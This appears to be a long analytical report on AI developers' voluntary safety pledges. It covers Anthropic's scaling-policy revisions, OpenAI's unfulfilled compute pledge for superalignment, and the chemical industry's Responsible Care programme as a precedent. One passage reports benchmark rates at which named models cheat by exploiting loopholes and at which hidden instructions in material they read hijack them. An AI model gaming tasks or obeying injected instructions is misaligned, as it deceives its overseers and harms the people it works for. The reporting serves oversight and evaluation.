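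The accord of September 2026 allows a better test. Five of its six signatories are in the index, and the July edition recorded their arrangements less than three months before they signed. At that time, almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Outside testers did examine some models, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their testers, and other companies disclosed little about their testers' independence or freedom to publish. Anthropic has relatively little to add under the accord because its framework already provided for outside reviews, while xAI would have to create nearly all the oversight. If a later edition recorded an audit body and a board committee at xAI, the accord would be a more likely cause than an existing trend.

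### Whether safety tests measure safety

Part of a developer's grade for current harms comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that anyone can use to compare models. Developers cite good results on them as evidence of their care. Ren, Basart and colleagues examined in *Safetywashing* (2024) whether many of these benchmarks were really measuring general capability. They ran dozens of language models through tests of general ability and combined each model's results into one capability score, using a statistical method that finds the single scale on which the models differ most. Then they calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark tracked the capability scores.

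Scores on many safety tests, including well-known tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, closely followed models' general capability. A developer could therefore raise its safety score by building a more powerful model, as it already planned to do. By Spence's condition, such a score is a poor signal of care because a careless developer can get it just as easily. On tests of dangerous knowledge, however, more capable models tended to do worse, so a good result was more likely to reflect deliberate work on safety.

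An improvement that correlates with capability can still benefit users, as when a stronger model makes fewer false statements. The charge of safetywashing applies when the developer presents the improvement as the result of special effort, or uses it to reassure people about dangers that grow with capability.

In 2026, one of the index's reviewers still complained that companies market their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are small for the largest risks. Others described a good benchmark result as little more than "basic functionality". The institute advises readers to treat such results as a minimum, and its grades reflect that. Alibaba Cloud did better on benchmarks than the reviewers expected and got a C- for current harms, but it failed on risk assessment, where it had published almost nothing about its own testing for dangerous capabilities.

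Newer tests focus on how models behave when they act on their own. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, describes 17 benchmarks gathered by the safety company Gray Swan. One measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Another measures how often an attacker can take control of a model by hiding instructions in material it reads. Two other Google models did best on this test, with attackers succeeding 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time within 15 attempts.

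These gaps are large enough to suggest that developers can influence such behaviour, though the results alone can't show how much of each gap comes from safety work and how much from ability. Such results are still harder for a developer to arrange than a published policy. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open model came last in the test of hidden instructions, where attacks on it succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time.

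## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme as a measured precedent

AI pledges lack both a record of what companies did before signing and a set of similar companies that never signed. The American chemical industry has both. Most chemical companies never joined its safety programme, Responsible Care, and since 1987 chemical plants above a minimum size have had to report their toxic emissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency every year, whether or not their owners are members.

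### Why competitors wrote a joint code

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also harmed Union Carbide's competitors. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. The industry's own polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

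King and Lenox compare the chemical industry's reputation to a shared fishing ground. Any company can damage it, and a careful company cannot restore it alone. Laws passed after one company's accident also bind every company, yet each would rather let the others pay for improvements. But overfishing hurts fishermen directly, whereas pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through public opinion. A trade association can therefore protect its members by improving public opinion without reducing pollution. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found them only in industries that the public saw as untrustworthy, lacking self-control or inherently unsafe.

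The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The American version had six codes with more than 100 management practices in areas such as emergency planning and waste. The codes specified which procedures companies should have, but companies chose their own targets. King and Lenox note that a company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

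Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider checked it. The association had never expelled a company for falling short, partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another. The association's approach, which one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", relied instead on embarrassment at meetings of chief executives, on new norms, and on members teaching each other better methods.

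### Who joined, and what happened to their pollution

King and Lenox followed about 1,500 companies and their 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated each plant's expected emissions for the year from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions differed from that estimate.

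Responsible Care members tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, as one would expect, since such companies had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also tended to pollute more than comparable non-members. Economists call this adverse selection, where an offer open to everyone appeals most to the participants its sponsors least want.

An invented example shows how audits can change which companies join a voluntary programme. Suppose membership costs 2 and nobody checks on members. Membership protects a company against suspicion, which is worth 1 to a clean company and 6 to a dirty one. The clean company would lose 1 by joining, so it stays out, while the dirty one gains 4. Now add an audit that costs the clean company 1 and forces the dirty one to spend 8 on repairs. Because membership now shows that a company is clean, its value rises to 5 for the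 clean company and 8 for the dirty one. The clean company now gains 2 by joining, while the dirty one would lose 2.

The chemical data only partly fit this story. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join after 1990 or that clean ones were leaving. Many members had belonged to the association before it had a code, and heavy polluters have good reason to join a body that lobbies on environmental law, so many of the code's worst performers may already have been members when it was introduced.

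From 1990 to 1996, Responsible Care members improved their emissions, relative to those of comparable companies, more slowly than non-members did. The difference was about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes. The annual rate at which non-members reduced their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rate rose by less than 2 points.

King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates its benefit, because it led non-members to improve too. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the decade. The Duke Chronicle reported in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that Lenox attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

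A larger difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems joined in search of help, members would look bad even if the programme helped them. King and Lenox tried to address this by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between companies. Members' disadvantage was then no longer statistically significant. But this method can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did.

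Gamper-Rabindran and Finger took another approach in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 2,735 plants up to 2001. They looked for circumstances that affect whether a company joins the programme but not how much a particular plant emits. For example, suppose Dow Chemical joins because local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey has made membership more worthwhile. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. If membership reduces pollution, it should do so at plants like the one in Louisiana.

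In a simple comparison, pollution per employee was about 20 per cent higher at members' plants. After the correction, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 per cent, small enough to be due to chance. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from which companies joined. The correction relies on the doubtful assumption that cleaner methods don't spread between a company's plants. In the Dow example, though, such spreading would make the Louisiana plant cleaner and the programme look better than it was.

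A later version of the analysis, with 3,278 plants, was less favourable to Responsible Care. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants, while pollution across the sample was falling by 4 per cent a year. The estimate changed enough between versions to warrant caution, but neither version found an average reduction, and neither did King and Lenox.

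Joining a safety programme could lead a company to pollute more because, according to King and Lenox, membership makes companies look alike and so relieves the worst of them of pressure they would otherwise face. Economists call the resulting temptation to slack off moral hazard. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's results suggest that it was strongest among plants that were already fairly clean, while some of the dirtiest members cut their emissions a little.

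### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, announced that it would replace the codes with a single management system and require members to have independent auditors certify it. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete the audits by the end of 2007. This reform should have helped if the reasoning in the invented example is right.

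In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after Responsible Care introduced third-party certification. They used data on 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic made a similar comparison for 1,136 plants in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no significant effect on accidents.

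One likely reason is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, so a company with modest goals could pass. Another is that laws and regulations had come to cover much of what the programme did, which left certification less to add. In an early draft of their study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite an estimate that they covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

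Certification has worked better elsewhere. The same draft describes two careful studies of ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which Responsible Care modelled its certification. The studies found that certified plants cut their pollution more than others did. But companies choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, so those that have it may already have been keener to cut pollution. The American Chemistry Council required certification of every member.

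King has since argued that effective programmes need impartial checks and a way to discipline members, such as pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that says his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The later studies of emissions and accidents give that claim little support. They are also relevant to the White House accord of 2026, because its auditors will likewise check a company's controls rather than how much risk it accepts.

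Responsible Care's best result is that participation reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found this in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, which studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, before certification began, and again corrected for companies' choice to join. The contrast with pollution makes sense because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A company therefore has reason to apply a competitor's advice about preventing explosions even if nobody is watching. By the same reasoning, a voluntary AI code should do more to prevent the theft of a developer's models, which seriously harms the developer, than to prevent harms to other people.

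### Whether voluntary action weakens the demand for law

A code that achieves little may still do harm if it persuades people that they don't need a law, an effect called crowding out of regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this with experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. Participants received information about voluntary environmental programmes, and the experiments measured how much each group still wanted government regulation. The materials covered six issues and distinguished deep from shallow steps.

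Modest voluntary steps made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The result is more troubling for officials and activists, who follow the subject for a living or out of conviction and might be expected to be harder to satisfy. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In their working paper a year earlier, Malhotra and colleagues (2017) had reported the effect only when nearly all companies joined.

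These results come from survey answers, and a drop in support for a law does not necessarily stop it from passing. The drop is harmful when people accept a weak promise in place of a stronger rule, but a voluntary step that solves the problem may make a law unnecessary. In an account for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra gives the example of stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall sharply and may prevent a new tax.

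Voluntary action can also lead to stricter regulation. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* cites research suggesting that regulators may demand more of companies that advertise their good conduct. Some companies may even exceed legal requirements to bring about tougher rules that burden their rivals. If Responsible Care was meant to prevent regulation, it did not do so for long, since regulation spread to most of its activities within 14 years. The programme may have slowed that spread, but nobody can observe how fast it would have happened otherwise.

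No similar experiment on AI companies' pledges appears to exist. One could show voters and legislative staff a safety pledge, vary how demanding it is and how many developers have signed, and ask what laws they would support. Until someone does, the environmental results are the best available guide, and they suggest that a pledge signed by nearly all the leading developers would weaken demand for legislation the most. Such a pledge also provides the least information about how developers differ. AI developers can also influence legislators by lobbying, so even a good experiment would measure only part of their effect on the law.

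### How far the comparison carries to AI

AI safety has no agreed unit of measurement comparable to pounds of emissions, and accident counts are a poor substitute. King and Lenox studied emissions partly because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a company, and the catastrophes that AI developers warn about would be rarer still. Outsiders can measure some model behaviour, but nobody has ten years of comparable figures from every developer.

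Even in the chemical industry, the official reports left out how much each plant produced, so King and Lenox had to match them with employment records to work out which companies polluted heavily for their size. If members of Responsible Care could hide behind a common label in one of the most closely measured industries in America, AI developers should find it easier. That is a reason to expect less from AI pledges, though it doesn't show that AI developers are less sincere.

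The small number of frontier developers is more encouraging. Each member of a large group can hope that the others will do the work, but in a small group a single company may care enough about the shared reputation to do more than its share. King and Lenox cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. It dealt with fewer companies than Responsible Care did, and one detailed study judged it highly successful.

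But the nuclear industry had other advantages. Regulation limited economic competition between the companies, and the institute could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency with the power to shut a plant. The institute twice gave its assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI developers compete hard, and their pledges to the American government name no agency that can act on an auditor's bad report. A code is also harder to evaluate in a small industry because, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out, companies in concentrated industries tend to adopt a code at almost the same time, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

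The AI industry also moves much faster than the chemical industry. Chemical companies took five years after Bhopal to adopt a code, and another 18 years to complete the first round of outside audits. King and Lenox published their evaluation more than ten years after the programme began. It was still useful because many of the same plants were running and the association could still change its rules. AI developers signed their three major pledges in just over three years, and an evaluation that took as long as King and Lenox's would describe models that nobody uses any more. However, frequent releases give outsiders more chances to check whether a developer has kept a specific promise.

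## Companies' own promises to pause and to reserve computing power

In 2023, two AI developers voluntarily made unusually specific promises. In July, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. In September, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Either promise would have been expensive to keep, so each seemed to be evidence about the company behind it. Neither promise has held in the form most readers understood at the time.

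### The pause in Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It was the first such policy published by any company, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic (2023) presented the policy as "a public commitment to a concrete framework" for managing catastrophic risks. It defined these as risks of harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, directly caused by an AI model and which would not have happened without it.

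The policy consisted of if-then commitments. Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards against misuse and theft. If a model became dangerous enough, Anthropic had to apply the next level's safeguards. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, promising to write the ASL-4 rules before it reached ASL-3. It warned that ASL-4 might require solving open research problems.

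Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company is about to build a model that needs safeguards it does not yet have. The pause would last until it had them. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the system.

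The first major revision, in October 2024, gave Anthropic more discretion. The company no longer named its tests in advance, arguing that fixed tests could miss new dangers or exaggerate old ones. Instead, it had to make a case that a model was far enough from a dangerous level. A threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without help became a checkpoint that only prompted more testing. But the summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still included the main promise, a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the promise changed, repeated those words.

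The if-then structure had its first serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest models would give little help to someone seeking a chemical or biological weapon. It activated ASL-3, which required classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and later led its rewriting, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without a policy very much like this one. The work needed help from busy people all over the company, and a public goal gave them a reason to prioritize it.

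The safeguards also cost Anthropic business. thezvi, a newsletter on the AI industry, reprints a reply that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to a critic in autumn 2026. Amodei says the classifiers block so much legitimate biology that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. He has an obvious interest in stressing the sacrifice, but customers can check whether a model refuses to answer them. This part of the promise therefore changed what Anthropic did, and a company indifferent to the risk would have had little reason to accept the lost business.

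### What version 3.0 dropped and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, the company separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding safeguards into the second category.

| | First version, 2023 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind a model's capabilities | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic must delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals |
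| Safeguards for much more capable models | Anthropic will define them in time and meet them | Anthropic recommends them to the industry, without promising to meet them alone |
| Targets for safety work | The requirements of the next safety level | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Reporting on risk | Centred on whether a model has reached a set level | A Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger |

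Anthropic must delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now, it defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make the same argument. Anthropic must then contain the risk at least as well as they do, and delay until it can.

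That does not cover the situation many people worry about most, where several developers are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic may still choose to pause in that case, but it has not promised to. If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but this need not involve a delay. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. Version 3.4, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and its table of contents still lists an appendix of commitments about competitors.

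The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable. One is to find weaknesses in its safeguards better than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme do. Another is to keep central records of all important development work and have AI search them for signs of sabotage or theft. In the post that introduced the new version, Anthropic (2026) describes these as public goals on which it will grade itself, rather than hard commitments. Anthropic can change the goals, though it promises to try not to lower one simply because it is falling short.

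Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every publicly available model and any internally used model that poses significant extra risk. The company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and goes ahead partly because rivals would pose similar risks anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the report.

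The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Reviewers would see almost the full report, could have no financial interest in Anthropic, and could publish their criticisms. Karnofsky would ideally have set a lower threshold, but thought suitable reviewers would be hard to find. GovAI considers the reports and Roadmap valuable for transparency but notes that they still rest largely on Anthropic's own reporting. Outsiders may therefore learn more about a dangerous model than before, although Anthropic now promises less about how it will respond to one.

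### Anthropic's reasons for changing the promise

The first of Anthropic's three main reasons is that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but an ambiguous crossing was unlikely to do so.

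Governments had also moved slowly, and in Washington competitiveness had become a higher priority than safety. The third reason is that Anthropic might be unable to meet the higher safety levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, alone. The company cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security capable of stopping the best-resourced state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the two levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

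Anthropic argues that a pause could leave the world less safe, because if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. This argument depends on how close the rivals are and how they would respond. It also serves Anthropic's interests, since the company would lose a great deal of money by pausing, so an audience should want evidence about the rivals before accepting it.

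In his own explanation, Karnofsky also describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the abilities that would cross a threshold, or that safeguards were on track. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the safeguards ready without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Anyone who concluded that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore be calling for a step that could do the company extreme damage. Karnofsky felt this pressure, but he does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable judgements.

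Suppose the evidence is unclear, and declaring that a model has crossed the line would force a pause that loses the company 100 units. If the company denies the crossing, there is a one-in-ten chance that someone later proves it wrong, in which case it would lose 200 units through damaged trust. The expected loss from denial is only 20, so the company has a strong reason to deny. If admitting the crossing only obliged it to publish an uncomfortable report, at a loss of 5, the company would lose less by admitting it.

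This is a good argument against letting a company judge a threshold that could halt its own business, but keeping the threshold and having someone else judge it would also solve the problem. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that third parties should eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Karnofsky would reply that the science is too unsettled, and good reviewers too scarce, to hand over the decision now. Version 3.0 also doesn't remove the pressure entirely, because a finding that a model is "highly capable" can still trigger outside review or a delay.

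### Whether the pause was ever a commitment

Critics object that a promise to pause matters only when the company would rather continue. If Anthropic can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches, they argue, it was never a commitment. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose criticism prompted Amodei's reply, lists the new version of the policy among the reasons to doubt what the company stands for. Another critic recalls that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees told him it was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

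Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer commitment. This concession is fair, because Anthropic had highlighted the pause and twice repeated its promise not to train or deploy without safeguards.

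The repeated-game condition helps show which parts of the promise were credible. In the earlier example, a developer whose audience was certain to notice a breach stood to lose 18 in trust. If skipping the ASL-3 safeguards would save it 5 and avoiding a pause of several years would save it 40, the developer installs the safeguards but refuses to pause, even though the same document requires both.

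These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits what happened. Anthropic reports that it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but that it might be impossible to reach the higher levels alone. The critics are therefore wrong if they mean that the policy never constrained Anthropic, but they are probably right that it would not make Anthropic pause for long while rivals continued. Karnofsky comes close to agreeing, since he does not believe that such a policy would make any frontier developer slow down significantly by itself.

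A right to revise also reduces how much a promise covers. If the audience punishes an open revision only a third as severely as a breach, the developer loses 6 instead of 18. It will then revise away any rule it would lose more than 6 by keeping, including those between 6 and 18 that it would otherwise have kept. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is wrong. That would work well if outsiders could tell a rule that was bad for safety from one that was only bad for business, but a rule requiring a long pause could be bad for both.

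Anthropic handled the revision more openly than it might have, publishing its reasons and keeping a record of changes. It says it acted before the old text would have required a pause. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and thought waiting until the last moment would have looked much worse. But the new text permits releases that the old one would have forbidden.

Anthropic could also have kept the old promise and openly invoked an exception when the time came. METR proposed such an exception in 2023 when it introduced the idea of these policies, which Karnofsky worked on. Under that exception, a developer that continued because of reckless rivals would have had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now doubts that this would cause productive alarm. With the evidence still unclear, he expects people would ignore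 the warning and other developers would conclude they could drop their commitments too. He also thought staff could not work towards the Roadmap and the old requirements at the same time.

GovAI concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. People who believed the old promise were planning around a pause that probably would not have come, so the correction is useful to them, though it would have been more useful in 2023.

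### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

OpenAI's pledge to reserve computing power did not depend on a threshold. On 5 July 2023, the company announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years. The company was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Compute is processing capacity, in practice time on expensive specialised chips.

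OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but many people remembered the promise as a fifth of all its computing power, a total that could grow. OpenAI also did not specify how it would divide the amount between the four years. One person who knew the team's work told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that nobody had explained whether the pledge meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

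*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six anonymous sources, who all said the team never received close to 20 per cent. Its quarterly allocation was far smaller, and managers routinely rejected its requests for more between allocations. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. By then Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

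*OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes an April 2026 investigation for *The New Yorker* by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in which four people who had worked on the team or closely with it estimated that it received only 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute. A researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Researchers believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, but the company disputes this.

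OpenAI denies that it broke the promise. In a 2024 letter to US senators, it wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, and that it was still keeping the commitment. The original announcement gives this some support, because OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But in the announcement OpenAI reserved the computing power for aligning superintelligence, whereas in the letter it referred to AI safety in general, which could include much of the routine work on existing products. OpenAI also presented the new team and the 20 per cent as parts of one effort in the first lines of the announcement.

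It is unclear from the figures whether OpenAI broke the literal promise. Suppose it had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and so had promised 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. A team with 2 per cent of the company's compute would get 2 units a year if the total stayed at 100, which is too little, but 6 if the total grew to 300, which is enough. On the most lenient reading, OpenAI could also still deliver most of the promised compute before July 2027. To check, an outsider would have to know how much compute OpenAI had secured in 2023 and how much it has since used for alignment, and the pledge did not oblige it to publish either figure.

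There is much stronger evidence that OpenAI failed to do what it had led its researchers to expect. Two news organisations reported this from several people close to the work, Leike said much the same under his own name, and OpenAI seems never to have given the team a schedule for receiving the rest of the computing power. OpenAI's remaining defence is that other teams got the resources. According to Tech Brew, when *The New Yorker* asked to interview OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a company representative replied that this was "not, like, a thing". A representative's remark proves little about how the company uses its chips, but this one does not support that defence.

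OpenAI benefited from the pledge early but would have had to provide most of the computing power later. Leike told *The New Yorker* that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool", and OpenAI had to compete for researchers who care about safety. In Quek's terms, the pledge was an installment cost, but nothing forced OpenAI to keep providing the computing power. Sutskever could argue for the team's share while he was influential, but he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage became worse after that, although one insisted that it had existed from the start.

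The team's members knew about the shortfall firsthand because their requests had been rejected. They could punish the company by leaving, and some did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, said that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle such systems responsibly. Fortune (2024) listed more departures that August, including that of OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Nobody has shown how many of these people left because the company hadn't provided the expected compute.

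Employees also had reasons not to tell anyone else. OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company, or even from mentioning the ban, and allowed it to take back their shares if they did. These terms made customers and legislators less likely to learn what the staff already knew. Altman said that he had been unaware of the provision and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's shares, and that the company was changing the paperwork. Anthropic's current policy promises that no such agreement will stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

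### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made safety promises that depended on their competitors before Anthropic did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was less specific in its February 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

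A promise to pause only if a rival does too can be easier to believe than an unconditional one, even though it sounds weaker. Suppose a developer loses 20 by pausing if its rival continues, 5 by pausing if the rival also pauses, and 18 in trust by breaking a promise. If it promises to pause whatever happens, everyone can see that it will break the promise if the rival continues, because it would lose 20 by pausing and only 18 by breaking its word. If it promises to pause only when the rival does, it will keep the promise, because doing so never loses it more than 5. The rival also gains a reason to pause, since its competitor will then pause too.

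A developer's promise to pause if a rival does too only works if the rival wants both companies to stop. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. If he is right, the condition will never be met, and a developer could make the promise without ever having to keep it. The promise would therefore not show that the developer intends to pause.

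The condition should also concern something that changes the value of the safeguard. A long pause by one developer may achieve little if others carry on, so the developer can reasonably make its pause depend on what they do. But competitors' actions make little difference to how easily a company can publish its test results or protect employees who report problems. If a company makes measures like these depend on its rivals, the condition is probably just a way to avoid taking them.

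When it is unclear whether the condition is met, OpenAI's clause favours caution and Anthropic's favours going ahead. OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place until it has confirmed what its rival did, while Anthropic may continue until it has clear or strong evidence that it must delay. Both companies interpret the evidence themselves, though OpenAI must announce that it is using its exception and Anthropic must explain in a Risk Report how rivals affected its decision.

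Anthropic's second condition is especially demanding because it covers every competitor that has a highly capable model or is about to have one. If there are four such competitors, and Anthropic has a 50 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each, independently of the others, it will have strong evidence about all four only about 6 per cent of the time. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition is met. Karnofsky sees these commitments mainly as a signal of the company's intentions, and thinks both their benefits and drawbacks are fairly small.

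Developers could make a joint pause more likely by agreeing in advance on what would count as evidence. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' safety commitments, recommends that a company promise to take a costly step once it is assured that all other frontier developers will do the same, and explain how they could assure it. Rivals that want a joint pause would then know what to show, and outsiders could tell when the company could no longer use its rivals as an excuse. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic found strong evidence that its own models were safe from catastrophic misalignment, it would publish that evidence or offer it privately to the relevant parties. But version 3.0 does not specify what a competitor would have to show Anthropic.

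## Models that developers announced but held back

A developer can also show caution by not selling a model it has already built. This looks more convincing than a promise to pause, because the developer starts losing sales at once. But people who can't use the model must rely on the developer for most of what they know about it, including how dangerous it is.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

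On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It released a version less than a tenth of the size, along with a technical paper.

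OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It expected that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. The evidence it published that day was mostly about the model's ability, and included record scores on several language tests and sample texts hand-picked by staff, but it listed misuses only as possibilities.

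Evidence about the danger came later, as OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explained that the intervals gave time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three largest versions, the average ratings were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, in order of model size. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model.

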